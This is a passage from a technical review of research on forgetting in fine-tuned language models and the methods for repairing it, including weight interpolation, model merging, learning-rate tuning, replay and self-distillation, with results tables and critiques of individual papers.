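Li and colleagues train the gates to make the model more confident by reducing its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Training uses the text of 20,000 of the fine-tuning examples and takes 20 to 46 minutes on one GPU, but it doesn't reward the model for predicting that text correctly. SCALE therefore needs training text as well as the two sets of weights, and the finished model needs the gates whenever it runs.

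Reducing entropy makes the model more confident, which helps only if it already leans towards the right answer. If it leans towards a wrong one, the added confidence strengthens the mistake, as Li and colleagues show for a choice between two answers. Reducing entropy could also worsen calibration, which their accuracy tests don't measure.

They tested SCALE on three models fine-tuned on mathematics. The table compares it with plain LoRA and with DFT, a training method that gives less weight to tokens the model considers unlikely. The first column of scores averages five mathematics tests, and the second averages three general tests:

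| Model | Mathematics: base, LoRA, DFT, SCALE (%) | General: base, LoRA, DFT, SCALE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10.2, 15.5, 32.8, 37.8 | 25.7, 31.2, 31.8, 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0, 21.9, 37.5, 43.6 | 39.3, 41.0, 41.0, 45.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.0, 20.0, 34.7, 36.6 | 43.9, 48.2, 45.6, 48.3 |

Plain LoRA had already raised the general average of all three models, so these results are more evidence of a better target score than of repaired forgetting. Averaging also hides a loss on the 7-billion-weight model, where SCALE lowered the score on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 35.4% to 30.8% while raising the score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 49.1% to 64.5%.

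The SCALE scores are also somewhat optimistic because Li and colleagues trained gates with 42 pairs of limits and reported the pair that did best on the test questions. A developer would have to choose the limits without seeing those questions. Three runs of the smallest model with the same limits averaged 37.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the gain did not come from one lucky run. Training the LoRA delta further on the same 20,000 examples reached only 16.3%, and training the gates to predict the example text reached 16.2%.

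Most of SCALE's advantage in mathematics came from values of λ outside the 0-to-1 range of ordinary shrinking. In the smallest model, 39% of the values were negative and 43% were above 1. When Li and colleagues forced the trained gates to stay between 0 and 1, the model's score fell from 37.1% to 19.4%. Negative values, which reverse the weight change, were less useful for programming. In one experiment with the 7-billion-weight model, preventing reversal raised the HumanEval score from 49.8% to 52.6%.

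A simpler experiment used no trained gates and only switched the delta off for some tokens. Switching it off where it had made the smallest model less certain raised the mathematics score from 15.5% to 22.6%, while switching it off where it had made the model more certain lowered the score to 12.6%. The same delta therefore helped on some tokens and hurt on others, but a fixed λ applies the same scaling to both.

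## Tests on widely used post-trained models (2025–2026)

Most researchers tested these repairs on models they had fine-tuned themselves, often on one narrow task. Developers are more likely to start from a released model trained on far more data. Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting in such models and then tried to reverse it by interpolation. The models had forgotten less than earlier research suggested, and interpolation did not reliably help.

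### How much released models forget

Harmon and colleagues compared each released model with the checkpoint from which its training started. They used 12 benchmarks, which divide into nearly 100 smaller tests, and six sets of mathematics problems with free answers. They used the question-by-question count described earlier, corrected for lucky guesses, and called forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20% and high above 20%. The last column gives the corrected share that went from wrong to right:

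| Training | Models | Forgotten (%) | Gained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | 5 | 6.4 to 12.9 | 4.2 to 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | 9 | 6.7 to 13.0 | 7.4 to 11.4 |
| Reasoning training, from a pretrained model | 5 | 5.4 to 21.4 | 6.7 to 15.4 |
| Reasoning training, from a chat model, little data | 5 | 2.6 to 7.7 | 5.8 to 9.1 |
| Reasoning training, from a chat model, much data | 7 | 1.3 to 28.8 | 1.4 to 9.7 |

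Overall forgetting was low in 22 of these 31 models, moderate in seven and high in two. These ratings are based on the percentage of all questions forgotten, including those the model could not answer before post-training. Instruction tuning made Qwen2.5-7B forget 8.2% of all the questions, but the pretrained model had known only about 59% of the answers, so it lost about one in seven of the answers it had known. OpenMath2, a mathematics model built on Llama 3.1 8B, lost more than half of the answers its base model had known.

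Instruction tuning caused the largest losses in culture and general knowledge. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had a forgetting rate of 25.3% on the culture questions, compared with 10.8% overall. The culture category contains only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so this result is weak evidence about culture in general.

Models trained for reasoning on one or two subjects forgot more than models trained on a mixture. Training on small amounts of data did little harm. SFT and reinforcement learning caused similar amounts of forgetting. These comparisons don't show what caused the differences, because the released models also differ in starting checkpoint, size and data.

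### Interpolating released models

Harmon and colleagues then averaged three released models with their starting checkpoints. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, while OpenThinker-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, two reasoning models, started from its chat version. The paper gives scores for λ = 0.8 and λ = 0.2. This table compares each straight-line average with the fully trained model, again corrected for guessing. The Coder figures cover a broad set of benchmarks and the OpenThinker figures only MMLU:

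| Trained model | λ = 0.8: lost, gained (%) | λ = 0.2: lost, gained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 9.4, 11.4 | 6.6, 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 9.5, 10.0 | 11.1, 10.2 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 33.1, 1.8 | 28.0, 4.0 |

Models made by averaging the chat model with OpenThinker3 repeated words, phrases or numbers, often without giving an answer, and scored far below both of the original models. This is the kind of barrier described earlier.

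OpenThinker's MMLU score rose slightly, but MMLU doesn't measure the skill the model was trained for. Reasoning training had raised its score on the free-answer mathematics problems from 28.9% to 43.3%, and the paper doesn't report scores on those problems for the averaged models. Even on MMLU, the averaged model at λ = 0.8 lost 14.3% of the questions in mathematical subjects and gained only 7.5%, although its overall score rose.

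The Coder result is harder to interpret because the straight-line average at λ = 0.8 gained about as many answers as it lost, yet Harmon and colleagues conclude that even a small share of the base model degrades performance. The losses were concentrated in mathematics (17.1% lost, 7.7% gained), while culture improved (6.8% lost, 13.4% gained). SLERP did worse overall, losing 13.4% and gaining 9.3%.

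The paper may also have mislabelled the Coder models. The maximum possible forgetting in its tables depends only on the comparison model's score, so it can help identify that model. In most categories, the maxima listed for the base model match those for Qwen2.5-Coder elsewhere in the paper, and the maxima listed for the Coder model match those for Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, its chat version. The test may therefore have averaged the Coder model with its own chat version. The large gap between the SLERP and straight-line results is evidence against this, since the two paths are nearly the same when the weight change is small. Harmon and colleagues have released their records of individual answers, which might settle the question.

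### Weight drift and the number of models

Harmon and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. The first is that the weights had moved too far. They measure weight drift as the length of the delta divided by the length of the base weights:

| Model | Weight drift | Result of averaging |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 0.6% | described as mergeable, no scores given |
| OpenThinker-7B | 1.8% | slight overall gain on MMLU |
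| OpenThinker3-7B | just above 20% | collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 87% | mixed, with large losses in mathematics |

Four models are too few to establish a rule, and in these four, drift does not closely track the damage from averaging. The model with the most drift held up far better after averaging than OpenThinker3 did. If the Coder labels are wrong, the 87% doesn't describe the models that Harmon and colleagues averaged, and that row is not evidence for or against such a rule.

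Distance alone also explains OpenThinker3's results poorly. At λ = 0.2, the averaged model is only about 4% (a fifth of 20%) away from a chat model that works well, yet it lost 26.0% of all MMLU questions, about two fifths of those the chat model had answered correctly, and gained only 2.2%. The direction of the change may matter more than its length. A fault in the merged files could also produce repetitive output. Testing a very small λ, such as 0.02, would help distinguish these explanations, because a correctly merged model should then behave almost exactly like the chat model.

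Harmon and colleagues compared only finished models, so their evidence for the first explanation is a correlation. A direct test of weight drift would be to save checkpoints throughout one long fine-tuning run and average each with the base model, so that the drift grows while the data and starting model stay the same.

The second explanation is that they averaged only two checkpoints, while studies of model merging often combine eight or more. They did not test this by using more checkpoints. Averaging only two is unlikely to be the general reason, because most of the successful repairs described earlier, including WiSE-FT and the restoration of Llama's refusals, did the same.

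### Merging several specialists

More encouraging results come from He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*. They started from eight Llama and Gemma models with two to nine billion weights. From each they trained five specialists, in mathematics, programming, following instructions, languages and safety. They then merged each set of five into one model with eight different methods. The simplest kind adds the five deltas to the base:

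merged weights = base + λ × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ + Δ₅)

A plain average of the five specialists is the same formula with λ = 0.2. He and colleagues measured forgetting on tests of general knowledge, reading, question answering and translation. Smaller values of λ reduced forgetting, as did keeping only the largest or most useful entries of each delta. DARE's random deletion protected the old abilities less well, as its design suggests. The merged models also retained more of these abilities than a single model trained on all five subjects at once.

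These results do not contradict the failures with released models, because the experiments differ in three ways. First, He et al. trained their own specialists under controlled conditions, partly because released models are often incompatible. They cite a case in which merging CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat badly degraded performance, although both descend from Llama 2. Second, they wanted to combine skills, so λ had to be small enough to add five deltas together. Third, their main comparison is with joint training, so it shows that merging causes less forgetting than joint training, but not how much of one specialist's damage a smaller λ would reverse.

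Merging worked better on stronger starting models. The best methods kept about 80% of the specialists' performance when the pretrained starting models had two or three billion weights, and over 90% when they had eight or nine billion. They also kept over 90% when the starting models were already instruction-tuned. He and colleagues suggest that specialists stay closer together when they share more training, which fits the idea that drift matters.

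### Distance from the base in parameter-efficient fine-tuning

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest fixed. LoRA is the best-known example. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PEFT-Arena*, compared nine such methods with full fine-tuning on mathematics and medicine. (This is a different team from the one that proposed FAPM.) The table shows changes from the base model in percentage points. "General" is an average over tests of following instructions, factual questions and reasoning:

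| SFT method | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics: target, general | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, medicine: target, general |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +15.3, −12.7 | +2.8, −30.7 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | +7.2, −7.8 | −3.1, −28.8 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | +9.2, −22.2 | −20.3, −47.0 |
| OFT, block size 32 | +11.6, −2.6 | −1.9, −16.3 |

PiSSA is a version of LoRA that starts from the strongest directions of the base weights, and OFT rotates the weight matrices instead of adding to them. PiSSA and LoRA trained the same number of weights here, but PiSSA caused almost three times as much general damage to Qwen, so training few weights does not guarantee that a model will forget little.

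Huang, Peng and colleagues then interpolated between each base model and its fine-tuned version. The interpolated models often balanced old and new skills better than either original, and the fine-tuned models had consistently moved past the point of best balance. They conclude that distance from the base explains part of the trade-off. Methods with a better balance also changed the strengths and directions of the weight matrices in a more regular way, so two weight changes of the same size can harm old skills by different amounts.

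Three of the four methods in the table lowered Llama's medical score as well as its general scores. In such cases there is no medical gain to preserve when repairing the model, so the best λ may be zero.

An experiment with a small image classifier gives another reason not to rely on weight distance. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the classifier on a second task with penalties that limited how far its weights moved. The penalties reduced the drift, but accuracy on the first task still fell from 88.7% to about 18%. Weight drift takes almost no compute to calculate, and a large value is a good reason for caution, but testing is still necessary when the value is small.

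### A sweep of λ after reinforcement learning

Kumar and colleagues also published an unusually complete test of interpolation. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that reads images and text, on a navigation task in which it looks at a grid and writes a list of moves. They then tried nine values of λ and ran ten tests unrelated to navigation. CountBenchQA asks how many objects are in a picture, and RealWorldQA asks about everyday scenes:

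| λ | Navigation, target (%) | Average of ten other tests (%) | CountBenchQA (%) | RealWorldQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 3.5 | 50.8 | 82.5 | 58.4 |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 52.2 | 80.5 | 57.9 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 53.4 | 82.3 | 57.4 |
| 0.3 | 20.0 | 54.1 | 81.5 | 52.8 |
| 0.4 | 19.9 | 53.9 | 82.1 | 51.2 |
| 0.5 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 78.6 | 38.3 |
| 0.6 | 71.5 | 53.8 | 74.1 | 57.6 |
| 0.7 | 71.1 | 53.7 | 73.5 | 58.2 |
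| 0.8 | 65.6 | 53.8 | 72.5 | 59.1 |
| 0.9 | 64.7 | 53.0 | 71.1 | 59.5 |
| 1 (trained) | 78.7 | 52.1 | 71.3 | 59.2 |

No value of λ both preserved the navigation skill and restored counting. At λ = 0.4, the model recovered 96% of its loss on CountBenchQA but kept only 22% of its navigation gain. At λ = 0.6, it kept 90% of the gain but recovered only 25% of the loss, a 2.8-point difference that is within the margin of error.

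The navigation score also did not follow the smooth curve of the two-parabola calculation, which assumes that the trained model sits at the bottom of a smooth loss. Removing the last tenth of the delta lowered the score by 14 points, and most of the gain appeared between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6. This jump may be partly because each answer is a path of several moves. If a path needs ten correct moves, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time completes 35% of the paths, and a model that gets each one right 97% of the time completes 74%.

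The results on RealWorldQA were even stranger. Both original models scored between 58% and 60%, but the model halfway between them scored 38.3%. The margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues don't discuss it. The halfway model may have lost ability, or it may have failed to answer in the expected form. Several earlier papers recommend this halfway setting, λ = 0.5, as a default.

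In Kumar and colleagues' table, the averaged models from λ = 0.2 to λ = 0.8 had a higher mean score on the ten other tests than either of the two models being averaged. The trained model's mean may be slightly too low, because it includes a chart-reading score of 20.2%, whose margin of error better fits a score of about 28%. Kumar and colleagues, who propose a rival method that applies a penalty during training, nevertheless present the sweep as evidence that averaging forces a strict trade-off. The sweep covers one model, one target task and one training run, and it tests repair after reinforcement learning, so the results may not carry over to SFT.

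### How an average can hide a collapse

At λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the averages in the sweep differ by only 0.3 points, while the scores on RealWorldQA differ by 19. An invented example with fewer tests makes the problem easier to see:

| Model | Target (%) | Reading (%) | Facts (%) | Arithmetic (%) | Code (%) | Average of the last four (%) | Largest fall from base (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
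| Base | 40 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 65 | – |
| λ = 0.4 | 74 | 80 | 72 | 50 | 58 | 65 | 30 |
| λ = 0.6 | 74 | 72 | 62 | 76 | 50 | 65 | 4 |

The two averaged models have the same target score, and both match the base model's average score. The model at λ = 0.4 has lost much of its arithmetic ability, but a developer who looked only at those figures would think both repairs had worked perfectly.

A model's average score often hides a large drop on at least one test. Kumar and colleagues examined 68 training runs that learned their target task well enough to compare. In 20 of them, the average over the other tests fell by less than 5% or rose, while the score on the worst test fell by more than 20%. One navigation model improved by 0.4% on average but lost 40.5% of its CountBenchQA score. Adding CountBenchQA to the checks would not have been enough, because it was the worst test in only 32% of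 the runs, and seven of the ten tests were the worst for at least one model.

Their remedy is to report the average change over the *k* worst tests, starting with the single worst and adding one test at a time. With *k* = 1 the measure shows the largest collapse, and with all ten tests it is the ordinary average. In the example above, the changes at λ = 0.4 are −30, +8, +10 and +12 points, so the average is −30 for the worst test, −11 for the worst two, −4 for the worst three and 0 for all four. (Kumar and colleagues use percentage changes instead of points, but the steps are the same.)

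The worst of many scores is also partly due to chance. If ten tests each measure a change with a standard error of three points, a model that has not changed will on average appear to lose 4.6 points on its worst test. A developer should therefore repeat the worst test, or use more questions, before rejecting a value of λ over a small drop.

### Choosing λ

Computing an averaged model takes little computing time, but choosing λ takes test data and more computing time. A developer needs questions from the target task to measure how much the repair lowers performance there, and separate tests for each old ability that matters. OpenThinker's MMLU scores did not measure whether it had kept its new reasoning skill, and target-task scores don't measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests. The developer also needs a final set of questions not used to choose λ, because the best of nine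 noisy scores is usually slightly too high and makes the repair look better than it is.

Trying out settings can take up most of a merge's total running time, according to He and colleagues. TIES and DARE took longest because they have two settings to tune, the scaling factor and the share of entries to keep. Trying every combination of nine values for each would mean testing 81 models. Huang, Peng and colleagues propose a version of OFT that adjusts the weight change according to its geometry, so developers don't need to search through every λ.

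A sensible rule is to set a limit on the loss for each old ability, discard every λ that exceeds a limit, and choose the remaining λ with the best target score. In the navigation sweep, a limit of ten points below the base model on any test rules out the trained model, λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. The best remaining choice is λ = 0.6, which scores 71.5% on navigation. With a limit of five points, only λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2 pass, and the better of them scores 12.5% on navigation. A developer who needs the five-point limit would have to use a different repair or retrain the model.

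## Repair compared with careful training, replay and retraining (2025–2026)

When no value of λ is acceptable, a developer can fine-tune the base model again, more carefully. Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on new tasks without losing old abilities. Some of its methods change the weights in much the same way as shrinking does, while others keep training the model on old material or on text it generated itself.

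### Shrinking the change during training

One such method adds a penalty for moving away from the base weights. Its effect is easy to calculate if the target loss is a parabola around the fine-tuned weights:

target loss = lowest value + ½ (d − Δ)ᵀ H (d − Δ)

Here d is the change from the base weights, Δ is the change that fine-tuning would make without a penalty, and H is the Hessian of the target loss. The penalty adds ½μ times the squared length of d. At the new lowest point the slope is zero:

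H(d − Δ) + μd = 0

d = (H + μI)⁻¹HΔ

I is the identity matrix, so the penalty applies equally to all weights. Along a direction in which the target loss has curvature h, the model keeps a share h/(h + μ) of its change. With μ = 1, it keeps 0.9 of the change along a steep direction (h = 9) and 0.5 along a shallow one (h = 1). The penalty therefore removes a larger share of the changes that the target task needs less, while interpolation multiplies all changes by the same λ.

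Some changes that the target task needs may still harm old abilities. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses some old examples to estimate how much each weight matters to the old tasks, and replaces I with that estimate. If the importance along a direction is f, the share of the change kept becomes h/(h + μf).

Suppose the delta has length 1 along both directions, and the old task has curvature 1 along the first and 9 along the second. EWC with exact importances then does much better than interpolation:

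| Method | Share kept, first direction | Share kept, second direction | Target gain kept | Old damage remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty, μ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 97% | 31% |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 80% | 30% |
| EWC, μ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 91% | 9% |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 51% | 9% |

This advantage depends on the two tasks' losses being most sensitive to different directions. If the old task also had curvatures of 9 and 1, EWC would keep the same fraction, 1/(1 + μ), of both changes, which is interpolation. No method could then beat interpolation with a single λ in this simple model.

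In practice, EWC only roughly estimates importance, treating each weight separately and measuring at the base model. A developer must also choose μ before training and train again to try another value, which isn't necessary with λ.

### Smaller learning rates

Much of the damage may come from training with steps that are too large. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied the alignment tax, tested this on two tasks that open models do badly. In MedCalc, the model calculates a medical value, such as a stroke-risk score, from a patient's notes. In ESCI, it judges how well a product matches a shopper's search. The team usually measured general ability as the average score on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval.

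Many earlier studies of forgetting used learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁶, the models usually reached similar target scores and lost far less general ability. In some cases, however, the smaller rate still damaged general ability or noticeably lowered the target score.

Lin, Wang and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the damage. If G is the improvement on the target data, s the size of each training step, and k₁ and k₂ constants, then

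rise in old loss ≤ k₁G + k₂G²s

Smaller steps reduce only the second term, so the formula does not imply that a tiny learning rate prevents all damage. It also gives only an upper limit, and the actual damage may be far below it.

A second result is that the largest safe step is proportional to one over the square root of the number of *hard tokens*, the tokens in the training answers to which the model assigns low probability. Four times as many hard tokens would therefore halve it. This is consistent with an observation on ESCI, where models trained only on the final label tolerated a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ but models trained on worked reasoning did not.

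Their method, TALR (token-adaptive loss reweighting), makes hard tokens count for less. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses TALR for comparison, gives the weight of a token with probability p as

weight = p^(1/τ), but never less than 0.01

The temperature τ is the median loss of the examples in the current batch. At τ = 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and one with a probability of 0.2 gets 0.04. As the model learns the harder tokens, their weights rise.

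Lin, Wang and colleagues compared TALR with other methods, including averaging with the base model, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. FLOW gives more weight to examples that the base model already finds easy. The scores are averages over Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B:

| Method | MedCalc, target (%) | General (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 |
| Penalty on distance from the base | 50.6 | 69.7 |
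| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 |
| WiSE-FT (averaging) | 19.8 | 72.7 |

Averaging gave the best general score but lost most of the target skill, so this direct comparison is unfavourable to shrinking. But the table has only one averaged model for each starting model, so it shows the result at only one value of λ. A somewhat larger λ might have kept much more of the skill, because a MedCalc answer takes several correct steps, as navigation does, and most of the target gain in the earlier navigation sweep appeared within a narrow range of λ. The small learning rate had also caused little general loss for averaging to repair, except in Gemma, where averaging raised the general score from 67.3% to 76.4%.

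Using one learning rate for every method may also have put LoRA at a disadvantage, since it usually needs a larger one. TALR scored 2.5 points higher than plain SFT in general ability here but 3.3 points lower on the target, so plain SFT had a slightly higher combined score. Lin, Wang and colleagues conclude that TALR gives the best balance overall but that no method removes the trade-off completely.

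*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes tokens that get a low probability because the model is unsure from those that get one because the model is confident that a different token is right. The paper attributes much of the forgetting to the second kind and gives less weight to tokens where the model is confident. In mathematics, medicine and agent tasks, this matched plain SFT's gains on the target task and reduced general capabilities less.

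### Choosing settings by gain and retention

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that many comparisons make SFT look worse than it is because researchers often choose its settings by target score alone. The highest-scoring settings may do far more damage than others that score almost as well.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned to use software tools. Training with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch reduced the target score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's old abilities. The target test has 97 questions, so the 1.03-point difference is one question.

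They then compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which many researchers expect to forget less because it is *on-policy*, meaning the model trains on text it generates. In SDFT, the model writes an answer to a training question. A slowly updated copy, which also sees the example answer, then gives probabilities for each token of the model's answer, and the model learns to match them.

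Joshi and colleagues tried many settings for both methods and chose among them by the same criteria. One criterion was the largest target gain within a fixed limit on the average loss over nine old abilities:

| Target task | Loss of at most 2 points: SFT, SDFT | Loss of at most 3 points: SFT, SDFT |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | +34.6, +31.2 | +35.6, +36.0 |
| Tool use | +25.1, +27.1 | +28.5, +28.5 |
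| US bar exam questions | +7.3, +8.6 | +7.3, +18.5 |

SFT did about as well as SDFT on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, SDFT was clearly better once the limit rose to three points, so careful tuning does not always bring SFT level with SDFT. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates. However, it too needed tests of old abilities, because choosing its settings by target score alone sometimes lowered retention by several points for almost no extra gain.

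Two of their observations are relevant to why shrinking works. Severe forgetting began early in training, so running fewer epochs would not have prevented it. This fits poorly with the idea, also supported by overadaptation theory, that the last part of the weight change causes most of the harm. They also used three measures of how far the weights had moved and found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot severely and runs that did not. This is further evidence that distance from the base is an unreliable guide to damage.

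Most of the losses were on tests where the model writes out an answer, such as mathematics, code and responses to harmful requests. Multiple-choice scores were more stable. The models may have kept much of their knowledge but become worse at producing a valid answer, though Joshi and colleagues did not test this directly.

Tuning for retention can take fewer trials than a full sweep, which covered 21 settings per task for SFT. A simple search needed only four. It started with the smallest batch, then lowered the learning rate when old abilities fell by more than two points and raised it otherwise. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, and a setting 2.7 points worse than the best for the bar exam. Testing only general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, instead of all nine abilities, led to the same choices on all three tasks.

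A low learning rate can also slow training. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that halving an already low rate roughly doubled the steps needed to reach the same target loss, without further reducing forgetting. The parabola calculation gives the same result. After t steps at learning rate η, a model has completed a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ of its change along a direction with curvature h. When ηh is small, this fraction depends almost entirely on the product ηt.

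### Replay and its limits

Replay mixes old training data into the new training to reduce forgetting. Its usual drawback is that the old data may be secret, enormous or lost. Marek and colleagues show that a language model can often generate substitute text itself.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To get replay text, they prompted the original model with only the marker that opens a document, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data. They then penalised the fine-tuned model for changing its next-token probabilities on that text. This almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Text from another model's pretraining data worked equally well with this penalty. But when they trained the model to predict that other text instead of applying the penalty, it forgot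 more than with no replay, perhaps because it had to learn yet another kind of text.

Replay also removed the need for a low learning rate in small models pretrained on English and fine-tuned on Spanish, allowing fast training with little forgetting.

Even replay fails when a model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues trained a model with six million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, which brought it close to the most it could store. It could then learn Spanish only by losing English. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without that loss. Shrinking the weight change has the same limit, because it doesn't let the same number of weights store more. This may matter in practice because developers often train small models on very large amounts of text.

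In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the model generate new answers to questions from earlier tasks after each task. They keep the best answers, judged by a task score or by the model's own confidence, and mix them into the next round of ordinary SFT.

After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on eight tasks in sequence with plain SFT, its scores on the earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 13.9 points. Adding replay data equal to 1% of the new data reduced the drop to 4.3 points when the replay used the original answers, and to 2.3 when it used the model's own best answers (on-policy replay). With SDFT the drop was only 1.0 points, but the final average over all eight tasks was 61.2%, compared with 65.5% for on-policy replay.

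The scores for a second model, Qwen3-8B, raise doubts about these results. In the version that selects answers by confidence, Qwen3-8B scores exactly 2.58 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all eight tasks. With ordinary replay, it scores exactly 0.40 points higher on six of the eight. Two separately trained models would almost never differ by the same amount on so many tasks, so at least one set of scores is probably wrong.

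Chen and colleagues also report that replaying the model's worst answers did more harm than replaying the original answers. Since the worst answers were also the model's own output, this shows that using the model's own output is not enough to produce the benefit. Chen and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that the benefit comes from training on that output.

### When limits on the weight change fail

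Replay acts on the model's behaviour, while penalties and projections act on its weights or training steps. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, show that constraining weights or training steps can fail to preserve behaviour. They used LoRA to teach Mistral-7B-Instruct to label sentiment with codes. They tested the model before and after this training on 23 prompts, mostly about following a required format, that the original model had answered correctly.

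| Training | Old prompts, loose test (%) | Old prompts, strict test (%) | New task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100 | 100 | – |
| Plain SFT | 5.43 | 3.65 | 92.40 |
| SFT with 10% replay | 97.83 | 73.96 | 93.80 |

The loose test checks only as many tokens as the reference answer has. The strict test uses 120 other prompts and also requires the model to stop at the right point. Each figure averages eight training runs. Replay prevented nearly all the damage measured by the loose test and about three quarters of the damage measured by the strict test, without lowering the score on the new task.

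Ma and colleagues also tried projection, which removes the part of each training step that would raise the loss on a sample of old examples. In an earlier set of runs, all 8,192 steps met the condition of not raising this loss, but the Mistral models kept only about 4% of the old answers.

For example, suppose the old loss is half the squared distance from a point. A step at right angles to the slope meets the condition exactly but still raises the loss slightly, because the loss curves upwards. If each step is a tenth as long as the current distance, the loss grows by 1% per step and is about 3.6 times as high after 128 steps. In real training, the slope may also be out of date or come from examples that do not represent the abilities at risk.

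Adam, the optimiser in these runs, rescales each gradient before changing the weights. The projection preserved 97.83% of the old answers on the loose test when applied before this rescaling, but only 7.07% when applied after it.

EWC did no better than plain SFT in a further test. Mistral learned to classify news, then to classify sentiment, then to extract information. Scores on the first two tasks fell by an average of 21.9 points with either method, but by 1.2 with replay. The test had two runs per method and one version of EWC, so it does not rule out better results with other settings.

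Replay did not always help, and its measured effect on old prompts depended on the test. When the new task was sentiment labelling in ordinary words, replay raised the loose score on old prompts from 47.8% to 100% but lowered the strict score from 99.4% to 90.4%. When the new task was information extraction, it raised the loose score from 72.8% to 94.6% but lowered the strict score from 97.9% to 75.2%.

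### Repair by self-distillation

Someone who has only a finished model can still train it further. In *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a damaged model to match an earlier checkpoint's probabilities on text that the damaged model writes.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on science questions and then on tool use, which lowered its science score from 60.0% to 37.9%. Self-distillation with the original model as teacher raised the science score to 61.5% and the tool-use score slightly, to 66.0%. With the science-trained checkpoint as teacher, the science score rose further, to 65.5%, but the tool-use score fell to 57.7%.

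Part of this is new learning, since the repair uses science questions and the repaired model scores higher than it did before the damage. A test on Qwen3.5-9B with three random seeds suggests that distillation was not essential:

| Repair | Science (%) | Tool use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 67.7 |
| Self-distillation | 62.5 | 68.7 |
| Ordinary SFT on science | 62.9 | 67.7 |
| Replay of both tasks | 66.2 | 66.3 |

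The differences between self-distillation and ordinary SFT are no larger than the variation between runs. Self-distillation looked safer in a longer sequence of four tasks, where the developer wanted to restore tool use at the end. Ordinary SFT lowered the tool-use score from 70.1% to 56.7%. It also lowered the code score from 58.7% to zero, because the model no longer wrote code in the required format. Self-distillation left both scores almost unchanged.

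The paper is visibly unfinished. Its description of the experimental set-up still includes a note that it needs confirmation, and its explanations of why the method works after forgetting contradict each other. It also doesn't compare the method with interpolation, although the researchers had all the checkpoints needed to do so.

### HyperRepair

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the fine-tuned weights alone and attach a small second network. This network reads the model's internal activity and calculates a correction:

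repaired activity = fine-tuned activity + gate × correction

The gate depends on the prompt. It should be near 1 for general questions and near 0 for target-task questions, so the model behaves as before on those.

Training such a network for every damaged model would be slow, so the researchers trained a generator network to produce the correction network for a new model. To train it, they first fine-tuned one base model on nine tasks and trained a correction network for each fine-tuned model. The generator takes as input the average difference between the new model's internal activity and the base model's on 150 general prompts. Generating a repair takes less than a minute on one GPU and needs no examples from the new model's target task.

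In the main test, on three unseen target tasks and two base models, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' target score. The first figure is not the share of damage healed, because the damaged models already had 82.5% of the base score. The following averages come from the individual scores on 15 general tests:

| Base model | Base | Fine-tuned | After FAPM | After HyperRepair |
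|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 57.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 46.6 | 51.2 |

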